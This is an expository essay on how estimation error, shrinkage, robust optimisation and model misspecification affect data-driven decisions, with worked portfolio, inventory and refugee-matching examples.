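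It is worth accepting some bias to reduce variance. Suppose the best amount is $\mu$, and an unbiased estimate $V$ of it has variance $\sigma^2$. Using $cV$ instead of $V$ gives a squared bias of $(1-c)^2\mu^2$ and a variance of $c^2\sigma^2$, which add up to the expected squared error. Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.99 adds $0.0001\mu^2$ to the squared bias and removes $0.0199\sigma^2$ from the variance, so it reduces the error if $\mu^2$ is less than 199 times $\sigma^2$. A small enough reduction in $c$ always helps, but how small it must be depends on $\mu$, which the decision maker doesn't know.

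Bias and variance trade off evenly only under squared loss. *Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off* (Bear and Cushman, 2020) compares two darts players, one who always hits a few inches left of centre and one whose throws scatter widely around it. On a board with large scoring regions, the steady player wins by 400 points to 250. If only the very centre scores, the erratic player wins by 50 to nil. In the paper's normal model, a constant error of one unit and a random error with a standard deviation of one produce the same expected loss under squared loss. The random error produces 60% more expected loss than the constant one if loss grows with the cube of the error, and 18% less if it grows with the square root. A cautious rule can therefore do worse when only near-perfect results are rewarded.

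### Stein's result

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more quantities at once can improve on the unbiased estimates without knowing anything about the true values. He and Willard James gave an explicit formula in 1961. Let $V_1,\dots,V_N$ be independent normal estimates of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and write $|V|^2$ for the sum of their squares. The James–Stein estimate multiplies every $V_i$ by the same factor,

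$$1-\frac{(N-2)\,\sigma^2}{|V|^2}.$$

The unbiased estimates have a total squared error of $N\sigma^2$ on average. For the shrunken ones, expanding the square and integrating by parts over the normal distribution gives

$$N\sigma^2-(N-2)^2\sigma^4\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{|V|^2}\right].$$

The second term is positive whenever $N$ is at least three, so the shrunken estimates have a smaller total error for every set of true values. With ten estimates and $\sigma=1$, the total falls from 10 to 2 if all the true values are zero, and to about 8.6 if each of them is 2. The method works because noise inflates $|V|^2$ by $N\sigma^2$ on average, and with enough estimates, we can tell roughly how much of their size is noise from the data.

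Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so the error of any one estimate can still rise. The result doesn't help anyone pick the highest of the $N$ options, but it matters to someone deciding how much to commit to each. The shrinkage factor can turn negative when $|V|^2$ is small, and statisticians then usually set it to zero.

### How much to invest

According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Michaud described in 1989 how portfolios optimal on past data disappoint on new data, and called this the "error maximization effect". In *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, Kan and Zhou (2005) calculated the exact loss from estimation error for an investor who splits her money between a riskless asset and several risky ones.

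Let $\mu$ be the list of the $N$ assets' true mean returns above the riskless rate, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the returns, and $w$ the list of amounts invested. The investor wants a high average return but dislikes variance, with a strength $g$ called her risk aversion:

$$U(w)=w'\mu-\frac g2\,w'\Sigma w .$$

The investor finds portfolio $w$ as attractive as a guaranteed return of $U(w)$ above the riskless rate. The best portfolio is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu/g$, which is worth $S^2/(2g)$, where $S^2=\mu'\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. $S$ is the highest available Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation.

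Suppose she knows $\Sigma$ but has to estimate $\mu$ by the average returns $V$ over $T$ past periods. Plug-in optimisation holds $\Sigma^{-1}V/g$. If she holds a fraction $c$ of that portfolio and keeps the rest in the riskless asset, her utility is

$$\frac1g\left[c\,V'\Sigma^{-1}\mu-\frac{c^2}{2}\,V'\Sigma^{-1}V\right].$$

The first product averages $S^2$, because $V$ is unbiased. The second averages $S^2+N/T$, because the noise in each asset's mean adds $1/T$. Her expected utility is therefore

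$$\frac1g\left[cS^2-\frac{c^2}{2}\left(S^2+\frac NT\right)\right],\qquad\text{highest at}\qquad c^*=\frac{S^2}{S^2+N/T}.$$

Noise in the estimates makes the investor take positions that add risk but on average no return, so the best fraction is always below one. The example uses $S^2=0.02$, $N=25$ and $T=120$, which could be ten years of monthly returns on 25 shares. The table multiplies expected utility by $g$, so the figures hold for any risk aversion.

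| Fraction held | How the investor might arrive at it | Expected utility × g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full plug-in optimisation | −0.0942 |
| 0.50 | Halving every position | −0.0185 |
| 0.32 | Best fraction if S² were 0.10 | −0.0055 |
| 0.16 | Best fraction if S² were 0.04 | +0.0003 |
| 0.088 | Best fraction for the true S² of 0.02 | +0.0009 |
| 0.046 | Best fraction if S² were 0.01 | +0.0007 |
| 0 | Riskless asset only | 0 |

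For an investor with $g=3$, full optimisation is as bad as a certain loss of 3.1% a month, while perfect knowledge of the means would be worth 0.33% a month. The best fraction of the fully optimised position is worth only 0.03%. Holding no shares achieves 99% of the improvement that this fraction makes over full optimisation. An investor unsure of $S^2$ does better to guess too low, since using half the true value costs her less than using double.

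Kan and Zhou point out that full optimisation beats the riskless asset only if $S^2$ exceeds $N/T$. With 25 shares and $S^2=0.02$, this takes 1,250 months of data, or just over a century. By their formulas, having to estimate the covariance matrix as well lowers the value of full optimisation in this example to −0.218/g and the best fraction to 0.053. In an example of their own, with ten assets and a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the plug-in investor needs at least 296 months of data to beat the riskless asset.

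### The cautious fraction as an optimum

The investor who holds 8.8% of the plug-in portfolio has not necessarily stopped optimising. Suppose her prior for the mean returns is normal with mean zero and covariance $(S^2/N)\,\Sigma$, which makes the squared Sharpe ratio equal to $S^2$ on average. The sample means have covariance $\Sigma/T$, so the shrinkage formula from the previous section gives a posterior mean of

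$$\frac{S^2/N}{S^2/N+1/T}\,V=\frac{S^2}{S^2+N/T}\,V=c^*V .$$

An investor who maximises expected utility under this posterior holds the fraction $c^*$, which is the Bayes-optimal policy if the prior is right. A rule of thumb that gives the same fraction ("put a tenth of what the model recommends into shares") will do almost as well, but only because it happens to fit this market and this amount of data.

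Bayesian updating helps less when the prior is poor. Kan and Zhou prove that a Bayesian investor with a diffuse prior, which treats mean returns of any size as about equally plausible, beats the plug-in investor whatever the true values are. They also find another fixed fraction, depending only on $N$ and $T$, that beats the diffuse-prior Bayesian whatever the true values are. With the covariance estimated, the example gives −0.124/g for the diffuse prior and −0.073/g for the improved fraction, both far worse than buying no shares.

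The remaining difficulty is that $c^*$ depends on the unknown $S^2$. Since $V'\Sigma^{-1}V$ averages $S^2+N/T$, an investor who knows the covariance can replace $c^*$ by

$$1-\frac{N/T}{V'\Sigma^{-1}V},$$

which is the James–Stein factor with $N$ in place of $N-2$. Stein's guarantee carries over too. If the investor acts on a list of means $m$, her regret against the portfolio that is best for the true means is exactly $(m-\mu)'\Sigma^{-1}(m-\mu)/2g$, a squared error. The James–Stein portfolio therefore beats the plug-in portfolio on average for every $\mu$. In the example it yields about −0.007/g instead of −0.094/g. It removes 84% of the regret, and yet the investor would still be slightly better off with no shares, because with ten years of data even the question of how far to trust the estimates has a noisy answer.

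### What shrinking gains as data accumulate

Full optimisation costs $N/2gT$ in regret against the portfolio that is best for the true means. Moving to the best fraction recovers

$$\frac{(N/T)^2}{2g\,(S^2+N/T)} ,$$

which is a share $1-c^*$ of that cost. Ten times as much data cuts the cost to a tenth, but eventually cuts the gain from shrinking to a hundredth. The table keeps $N=25$ and $S^2=0.02$.

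| Months of data | Best fraction | Regret of full optimisation × g | Share removed by the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.09 | 0.1042 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 0.49 | 0.0104 | 51% |
| 12,000 | 0.91 | 0.0010 | 9% |
| 120,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1% |

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that something similar holds for a very wide class of problems. Empirical optimisation means choosing the action that would have done best on average in the data. Lam compares it with any family of rules that has a tuning parameter $\lambda$ and becomes empirical optimisation at $\lambda=0$. In regularised methods $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on extreme actions. In distributionally robust methods, which choose the action with the best worst case over a set of probability distributions around the data, it is the size of that set. The theorem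 needs the following conditions:

- The data are $n$ independent draws from one distribution, and the number of quantities to decide stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- The true objective is smooth, with zero slope at the best action and no direction in which value rises. (A second version of the theorem allows constraints, provided the same ones bind for the rule as for the best action.)
- The chosen action responds smoothly to the data and to $\lambda$. Its distance from the best action is an average of $n$ independent noise terms, plus $\lambda K$ for some fixed direction $K$, plus smaller terms.
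- The parameter $\lambda$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, and a small step in the direction $K$ away from the best action does change the objective.

Under these conditions, no choice of $\lambda$ does better than empirical optimisation in the limit. This holds for average regret against the truly best action, average squared regret, and any other measure whose penalty grows at a constant or increasing rate as regret grows.

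With a single quantity to decide, the proof is short. Let $Y/\sqrt n$ be the noise in the action, where $Y$ is normal with mean zero. Regret is then about

$$\frac k2\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\right)^2=\frac k2\left(\frac{Y^2}{n}+\frac{2\lambda KY}{\sqrt n}+\lambda^2K^2\right).$$

The first term is the regret of empirical optimisation. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the other two terms become negligible beside it and the rules perform alike. If $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly, the last term dominates and the modified rule is worse. If $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, all three terms are of similar size. The last term then adds a fixed amount to regret, and the middle term adds random variation that averages zero, because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely.

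The theorem doesn't contradict the portfolio result. With plenty of data, the best fraction falls short of one by about $N/(TS^2)$, which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$, and in that case the theorem implies no difference. Lam acknowledges that a well-chosen penalty can lower average regret by an amount of order $1/n^2$, but argues that extra scatter of order $1/n^{3/2}$ outweighs the gain. That argument is weak, because scatter that averages zero doesn't change an average, and in the portfolio example the best fraction multiplies the variance of regret by $c^{*3}(2-c^*)$, which is less than one. The theorem does establish that, once data are plentiful, the gains from caution are negligible compared with the remaining regret.

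Lam lists several situations that the theorem doesn't cover. In small samples, some inventory rules beat empirical optimisation for every value of the unknown demand parameter. Penalties also help when there are many quantities to decide and only a few matter. If the objective isn't smooth, the regret of empirical optimisation may fall only as $1/\sqrt n$, and in certain examples a robust method improves this to $1/n$. Pooling can also help someone who solves many similar problems at once, much as in Stein's result. The theorem formally covers misspecified models, but there it measures regret against the best action under the closest model in the analyst's class rather than the best action in reality, so it doesn't account for errors that more data do not remove.

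With a limited amount of data, an improvement on empirical optimisation nearly always exists, but it need not be more cautious. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, consider robust rules together with their mirror image, optimistic rules, which choose the action with the best outcome under the most favourable nearby distribution. Let $\delta$ measure the degree of robustness, with negative values for optimism. For small $\delta$, the expected reward changes by roughly

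$$\frac{A}{n}\,\delta-B\,\delta^2 ,$$

where $B$ is positive and $A$ can have either sign. A small step in the direction of $A$ therefore raises the expected reward, and the largest possible gain is $A^2/(4Bn^2)$. When $A$ is negative, the better rule is more aggressive than plug-in optimisation. The decision maker has to work out the sign from the same limited data, and an optimistic rule is always more sensitive to errors in the model than empirical optimisation.

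### Lower variance and fewer disappointments

Some advocates of robust methods accept that these methods rarely raise the average reward and defend them on other grounds. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, show that a robust rule behaves almost like one that maximises the average reward minus a penalty on its variance. The average reward is flat at the action that maximises it, so a small step of size $\delta$ away from that action lowers the average by only about $\delta^2$. The variance is generally not flat there and falls in proportion to $\delta$. A step of 0.01 therefore reduces the variance by something on the order of 0.01, but the average by only something on the order of 0.0001.

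Resampling two data sets gave estimates of the trade-off between the average reward and its variance. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of returns, every degree of robustness lowered expected utility, but one setting lowered it by 0.07% while cutting the variance of the reward by 42%. In a model that classified breast tumours from 569 cases, a little robustness improved the average score by 1.1% and cut the variance by about 33%. Using the customary confidence levels of 90%, 95% or 99% to set the robustness made the portfolios far too conservative.

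The variance here is that of the reward on a new case, not the variance of regret in Lam's theorem. Lam objects that any dislike of risk should already be part of the objective, as it is in the investor's utility function, which penalises risky returns. And when someone applies a decision to many future cases, the differences between cases largely average out. Gotoh and colleagues want less variance for a different reason. The average of a widely spread reward depends heavily on rare outcomes, which is where a model is most likely to be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for giving up a little expected reward to guard against errors in the model, but it doesn't concern sampling noise.

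*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) concludes that solving a distributionally robust problem is the statistically optimal way to turn data into decisions. This looks like the opposite of Lam's conclusion because the two results use different criteria. According to Lam, this line of work considers how often the true cost of a decision exceeds the method's estimate, and seeks the lowest estimate that a decision maker can rely on. This criterion measures disappointment, whereas Lam's measures regret. If a method guards against a very large set of distributions, the true cost will rarely exceed its estimate, because the estimate is so high, but its decisions may be poor. A bank that must hold reserves against the estimated cost may still care more about the estimate than about regret.

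### Correcting the promise

The portfolio example shows how the two criteria are connected. Measured on the data, a fraction $c$ of the plug-in portfolio appears to be worth $(c-c^2/2)\,V'\Sigma^{-1}V/g$. On average this exceeds its true value by

$$\frac{cN}{gT}.$$

In the example, the average disappointment under full optimisation is 0.208/g, exactly twice the regret against the best portfolio. Average disappointment is proportional to $c$, so the data overstate the value of bolder portfolios most. If the investor subtracts $cN/gT$ from each portfolio's apparent value and maximises the result, she gets $c=1-(N/T)/(V'\Sigma^{-1}V)$, the same fraction as before. Correcting for disappointment improves her decision here because the correction varies between portfolios.

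Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive corrections of this kind for a broad range of decision rules, including regularised and robust ones. Their criterion generalises the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models that penalises each model for the number of parameters it fits. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which makes the decision on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Splitting the data into five parts makes every rule look worse than it is, because each decision uses only four fifths of the data. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly avoids this, but the analyst must solve the whole problem again for each observation. The new criterion requires solving the problem only once, but the analyst must know the formulas for the objective and the decision rule, which cross-validation does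 not require.

In a test on portfolios of 40 assets chosen using 100 observations, with robust rules of varying strength, the uncorrected average made the portfolios look too good and five-fold cross-validation made them look too bad. The new criterion followed the true curve closely enough to find the best strength, which was above zero, so a robust rule beat empirical optimisation. Lam, a co-author, proved his theorem for samples that are large relative to the number of quantities to decide, and 100 observations for 40 assets is far from that.

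### Regret when the options are discrete

The squared-error argument relies on the decision maker being able to adjust an amount smoothly. When she must pick one of several separate options, a small error usually leaves the choice unchanged but occasionally flips it. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that average regret still grows with the square of a small error. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can flip the choice only when two options are within about $\varepsilon$ of each other, which happens in a share of cases proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each flip adds at most about $\varepsilon$ of regret, so average regret is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

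With two options the formula is simple. Let $p$ be the probability density, at zero, of the true difference in value between them across all the cases the decision maker faces. If the error in the estimated difference is small and independent of the true one, then

$$\text{average regret against the better option}\approx\frac p2\left(\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\right).$$

Suppose the true differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. An unbiased error with a standard deviation of 0.1 then causes an average loss of 0.002, and doubling the error to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.008. The rule that the loss grows with the square of the error fits these small errors but overestimates the loss from large ones. It predicts losses of 0.20 and 0.80 for errors with standard deviations of one and two, while the actual losses are 0.12 and 0.22.

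Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested whether regret grows with the square of the error, using problems whose feasible sets were a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. The estimated exponents ranged from 1.980 to 2.016. The proof of this rule requires the true values to vary smoothly across cases, so it would not cover someone who faces an unusual number of exact ties.

The paper also applies the result to a battery operator who trades electricity over 24 hours and plans with simulated prices. Giving more simulations to the situations where price noise was likely to change the plan reduced regret by 30.8% compared with spreading them evenly. If the operator averages $M$ simulated price paths, the variance part of regret falls in proportion to $1/M$. The bias part stays the same however many paths she simulates, because it comes from the program that generates them.

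## How optimisation exploits the errors of a simplified model

Collecting more data reduces the noise in an estimate, but it does not correct a model that has the wrong shape. Suppose the true payoff from an amount $x$ is $x-x^2$, which peaks at 0.25 when $x=0.5$. An analyst knows the payoff at only two amounts, 0 at $x=0$ and 0.24 at $x=0.4$, and draws a straight line through them, with a slope of 0.6. If she may choose any amount from 0 to 2 and uses plug-in optimisation, she picks 2, where the line predicts 1.2 and the true payoff is −2. Her disappointment is 3.2, and her regret against the best amount is 2.25. If she goes no higher than the amounts already tried, she picks 0.4 and gets the 0.24 she expected, with a regret of only 0.01.

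More data from the same range would not help. With unlimited points spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the least-squares line still has a slope of 0.6 and predicts 1.23 at $x=2$. Within that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.03, so a little noise would hide the curve. Shrinkage reduces disappointment but not regret. If the analyst halves the slope, the predicted payoff at 2 drops to 0.6 and disappointment drops to 2.6. She still chooses 2, because any line that slopes upwards is highest there, so regret stays at 2.25.

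Now suppose the true payoff is $0.6x$. The analyst sees the same two points and draws the same line, which this time is correct. Plug-in optimisation earns 1.2 and staying within the data earns 0.24, so staying within the data has a regret of 0.96. She cannot tell from the data which case she is in. If she gives the curve a probability of $q$, her average regret is $2.25q$ under plug-in optimisation and $0.01q+0.96(1-q)$ if she stays within the data. The two are equal at $q=0.3$, so staying within the data gives lower average regret only if she thinks the curve has more than a 30% chance of being right.

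The Bayes-optimal policy differs from both rules. It maximises the expected payoff, $q(x-x^2)+(1-q)\,0.6x$, by choosing $x=0.2+0.3/q$, or the limit of 2 if $q$ is below one sixth. At even odds the best amount is 0.8, twice the largest amount in the data. It yields 0.32 on average, compared with 0.24 for staying within the data and −0.40 for plug-in optimisation. Pessimism, which ranks amounts by a lower bound on their value, is a more gradual version of staying within the data.

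### An accurate model with a bad maximum

The line failed outside the data, but a model can also fail inside them. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a treatment can have any strength $t$ from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from zero to $y_{\max}$ at strength $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to zero at $t=1$. The historical data are unlimited and free of noise, and they cover the whole range evenly. An analyst fits a line through the origin, and its least-squares slope is

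$$\hat\beta=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

She therefore picks $t=1$, expects an outcome of $\hat\beta$ and gets zero. The best treatment would have yielded $y_{\max}$, so she loses all the available value.

The model can still be very accurate on average. Its mean squared error is $\epsilon(4-\epsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$, where $\epsilon=1-t_0$. If $y_{\max}=1$ and $t_0=0.99$, this is 0.0033, a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. But at the strength the analyst picks, the line predicts 0.995 and the true value is zero. Considering only strengths covered by the data would not have prevented this error, because the data include treatments up to full strength.

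The example is contrived, since the outcome collapses within the last hundredth of the range. With so much data, a careful analyst would also notice that treatments stronger than 0.99 have an average outcome of 0.5, while the line predicts about 0.99. Bastani and colleagues reply that real problems usually involve many characteristics, which leaves much more room for such errors. That seems right, because most combinations of characteristics are rare, and an analyst may have too few cases of each to check the model.

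### A false gain without a wrong choice

In the second example, the model can represent the true relationship, and the error comes from regularisation. An agency sends people to location A or location B. Each person has one characteristic $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true outcome is $bx$ in both places. The model has a term for the location, a term for $x$, and another term for $x$ that applies only at B. Almost everyone in the historical data went to B, so the last two terms are nearly indistinguishable.

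Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Two coefficients of $b/2$ have a smaller sum of squares than one of $b$ and one of zero, so the method splits the effect evenly between the two terms. The fitted model then predicts $bx$ at B, which is correct, and $bx/2$ at A, which is not. For a person with $x=-1$ it predicts $-b$ at B and $-b/2$ at A, so the plug-in policy sends her to A, along with everyone else whose $x$ is negative. The average outcome that the model predicts for this policy is too high by

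$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.2\,b .$$

Regret is zero because the location makes no difference to anybody. The false gain would still do harm if the agency paid for a new placement system to get it.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this false gain can persist as the sample grows, even while the model's average error goes to zero. For this result, they assume that the share of people sent to A shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They accept that without this assumption, the problem would eventually disappear in a correctly specified model.

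### Why the usual checks miss the error

Let $Q^*(x,t)$ be the true expected outcome for a person with characteristics $x$ under treatment $t$, and let $R(x,t)$ be the model's prediction minus that truth. Suppose the analyst chooses a policy $\hat\pi$ with one part of the data and evaluates it with a model fitted to another part. Her estimate of the policy's value then averages

$$E\big[Q^*(X,\hat\pi(X))\big]+E\big[R(X,\hat\pi(X))\big].$$

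The first term is the policy's true value. The second is the model's average error at the treatments the policy picks, which ordinary tests do not measure.

A test of accuracy averages the errors over the treatments that people received in the past. A policy that picks the highest predictions tends to move people to treatments for which the predictions are too high, and these treatments may be rare in the historical data. Random assignment makes the treatment groups comparable, but it does not correct the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Splitting the sample removes errors due to chance, because the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. In both constructed examples, though, the two halves yield practically the same wrong model, so checking one against the other does not reveal the mistake. Similar results across resampled data do not show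 that the model is right either, because a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time.

To find out how common the practice is, Bastani and colleagues surveyed the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. A keyword search found 875 articles. GPT-5.2, a language model, screened the titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the remaining 111 articles in full. In 55 of them, the authors estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision, and reported an improvement. In 53 of those 55 articles, they calculated the improvement with the same kind of model that produced the decision, and in 35 they used the same fitted model.

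Of these 53 articles, 25 defended the result by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation. None of the data came from a randomised trial. Most of the articles (35) used simple, standard statistical models such as linear or logit regression, where misspecification is a greater concern than overfitting. The survey covers one journal, and its screening deliberately selected abstracts that announced a gain. It shows that the method is common but doesn't measure how much of the reported improvement is false.

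### Refugee matching

In 2018 Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed in *Science* that resettlement agencies use past employment records to decide where to send refugees. A model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, and a program then assigns refugees to locations to maximise total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Bansak's team and a second team, led by Narges Ahani, predicted employment gains of between 22% and 75%. Both teams predicted these gains with the same model they had used to choose the assignments. Agencies in several countries have since placed thousands of refugees with similar systems.

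Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American setting in which no assignment could raise employment. They drew refugees with the published distributions of age, education, country of origin and other characteristics, and distributed them over 43 locations. A refugee's chance of finding work was

$$\tfrac12 f_X(\text{refugee})+\tfrac12 f_L(\text{location}),$$

so no refugee was better suited to one place than another. If two refugees swap places, their individual chances change but the sum does not. With every location full, all assignments therefore have the same expected employment. In each of 250 runs, the researchers optimised the placement of 1,000 new refugees, using models fitted to 33,000 earlier ones.

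The 2018 article's method, boosted trees, which adds up many small decision trees, predicted a gain of about 60%. A penalised logit regression and a random forest predicted smaller gains that were equally false. Ahani's team had tried to guard against such errors by evaluating their assignments with models fitted to resampled data. In the simulation, this check did not reduce the logit regression's error, and the boosted trees' error remained large. The check removed most of the random forest's error, but in other versions of the simulation the forest was also badly wrong, and sometimes too pessimistic.

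The simulation measures how much the evaluation overstates the gain, not regret. Every assignment has the same expected employment, so regret is zero whichever one the agency picks, and a more cautious rule could not have done better or worse. The result shows that the evaluation would have reported a large gain whether or not there was one. Bastani and colleagues warn that it does not show that the real assignments were ineffective.

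An evaluation can avoid the model altogether by looking only at refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them. This method, inverse probability weighting, gives each such refugee a weight of one divided by the chance of that placement, so that people sent to small locations count for more. Let $A_i$ be the location where refugee $i$ went, $g_i$ the location the policy would choose, $p_i$ the probability of the actual placement, and $Y_i$ one if the refugee found work and zero otherwise. The estimated employment rate under the policy is

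$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=g_i} Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=g_i} 1/p_i}.$$

The drawback is that few refugees qualify. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 in 1,000 would have gone by chance to the place the policy picks. With an employment rate of 34%, an estimate from 23 people has a standard error of about ten percentage points. According to Bastani and colleagues, the danger is therefore greatest with a moderate amount of data, enough to fit a convincing model but too little to check the policy without that model.

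They sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) returns to the real records of a large American resettlement agency, whose past placements had been close to random. It re-estimates the gains by inverse probability weighting and by an augmented version of that method. The augmented version starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the errors found among refugees who went where the policy would have sent them. It is reliable if the placement probabilities are right, even when the model is wrong. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Pooling means treating all locations with under 1% of placements as one. The observed employment rate was about 34% in both sets of data.

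| Data and models | Gain predicted by the model | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original article, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New models, placements of 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New models, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

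They report 30 such estimates, from three estimators in ten versions of the analysis. All 30 are positive, and 21 are higher than the model's prediction. Six of the confidence intervals include zero, and a seventh begins at zero. The estimates draw on overlapping groups of refugees, so they are not independent. Still, they are fairly good evidence that the matching raises employment, and there is no sign in them that the models systematically exaggerated the gain.

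The estimates are much weaker evidence about the size of the gain. Bansak and colleagues write that their estimates demonstrate that the original results did not come from the winner's curse. That claim is too strong, because an interval from −4.5 to 23.6 points is compatible with no gain and with one well above the predicted 13.2 points. All the estimates also assume that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chances. If many similar people arrive in one town and compete for the same jobs, the true gain would be smaller, and neither method would detect the reduction.

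Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made their models' predictions too conservative. If the models understated the real differences in how well refugees suit different places, they would still find a good assignment but underestimate its value. In Bastani and colleagues' example, regularisation instead created a difference that did not exist. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the use of regularisation alone whether a predicted gain is too high or too low.

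The reply also gives evidence about regret, which the simulation could not. The agency's most cautious option was to keep placing refugees as before. On the estimates without pooling, that rule would have led to between 4 and 20 fewer jobs per hundred refugees than full optimisation. Neither team tested an intermediate rule, such as moving only the refugees with the largest predicted gains.

### How far to rely on the model

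A shopkeeper deciding how much to order is better placed than a resettlement agency. Once she knows what past demand was, she can work out what any order would have cost her, including orders she never placed. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of using such data:

- Empirical optimisation picks the order that would have cost the least on average, given past demand. It needs no model of demand.
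- Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability distribution to past demand by maximum likelihood, then picks the best order under that distribution. This is plug-in optimisation.
- The integrated method also uses a model, but sets its parameters so that the order the model recommends would have cost the least on past demand.

If the model is correct and the sample is large, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest average regret against the truly best decision, followed by the integrated method and then empirical optimisation. The same ordering holds for the whole distribution of regret, so estimate-then-optimise is also the least likely to exceed any given level of regret. It does best because it fits the model by maximum likelihood. The variance of the estimate determines the regret, and no standard estimator has a lower variance under these conditions.

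If the model is wrong, the order reverses. The regret of empirical optimisation still goes to zero as data accumulate, while that of the other two methods settles at fixed levels:

$$\kappa_{\text{estimate-then-optimise}}\;\ge\;\kappa_{\text{integrated}}\;\ge\;0 .$$

The integrated method gives the best decision obtainable from any version of the model. Estimate-then-optimise uses the version that fits demand best overall, which may fit poorly where the fit affects the order.

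Suppose each unsold unit costs the shopkeeper 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs her 9. Her best order is then the 90th percentile of demand. She assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates only its mean, so with estimate-then-optimise she orders 1.28 more than the average of past demand. If her assumption is right, the variance of this order is $1/n$ after $n$ observations. With empirical optimisation she orders the 90th percentile of past demand, which has a variance of about $2.9/n$, so she needs nearly three times as much data to do equally well.

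Now suppose the true standard deviation is 1.1. Estimate-then-optimise then orders 0.13 too little, however much data she has. With 50 observations it is still the better method, with an average squared error of 0.041 compared with 0.071 for empirical optimisation. The two are level at about 140 observations. With 1,000 the errors are 0.018 and 0.0035, and the shopkeeper should have stopped relying on her model long before. (With one product and one parameter, the integrated method always places the same order as empirical optimisation. They differ when one parameter governs the orders for several products.)

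The 2023 theorems could not describe this gradual change, because in them the ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong by any amount at all. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) call this "discontinuous" in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* and work out the regret for finite samples in more detail:

$$\text{estimate-then-optimise: }\;\kappa_E+\frac{Z}{\sqrt n}+\frac{G_E}{n},\qquad \text{integrated: }\;\kappa_I+\frac{G_I}{n}.$$

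$\kappa_E$ and $\kappa_I$ are the fixed losses from before, $Z$ is normal noise with mean zero, and $G_E$ and $G_I$ are the random losses from estimating the parameters. The integrated method has no $Z$ term because its parameters approach the values with the lowest true cost, where a small error barely changes that cost. The paper describes the smaller fixed loss and the missing noise term as a double benefit, but only the smaller fixed loss lowers average regret, since $Z$ averages zero. When the model is nearly correct, $\kappa_E$ and $\kappa_I$ are almost equal and $G_E$ tends to be smaller than $G_I$, so estimate-then-optimise can still be the better choice.

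The outcome therefore depends on how large the model's error is compared with the noise in the data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by letting the misspecification shrink in proportion to $1/n^{\alpha}$ as the sample size $n$ grows. This is a mathematical device for keeping the two kinds of error comparable, not a claim that the real misspecification depends on the sample size. Noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the comparison depends on whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half.

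| Misspecification compared with noise | Lowest regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (α above ½) | Estimate-then-optimise | Empirical optimisation |
| Similar (α equal to ½) | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Larger (α below ½) | Empirical optimisation | Estimate-then-optimise |

In the middle case, empirical optimisation has the least bias and the most variance, estimate-then-optimise has the most bias and the least variance, and the integrated method falls between them on both. Lan and colleagues tested the theory on orders for several products, using a model in which the average demand for every product depended on one parameter. Estimate-then-optimise did best when the misspecification was mild and worst when it was severe. When the amounts of bias and noise were similar, the integrated method had the lowest regret, though the theory does not guarantee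 this.

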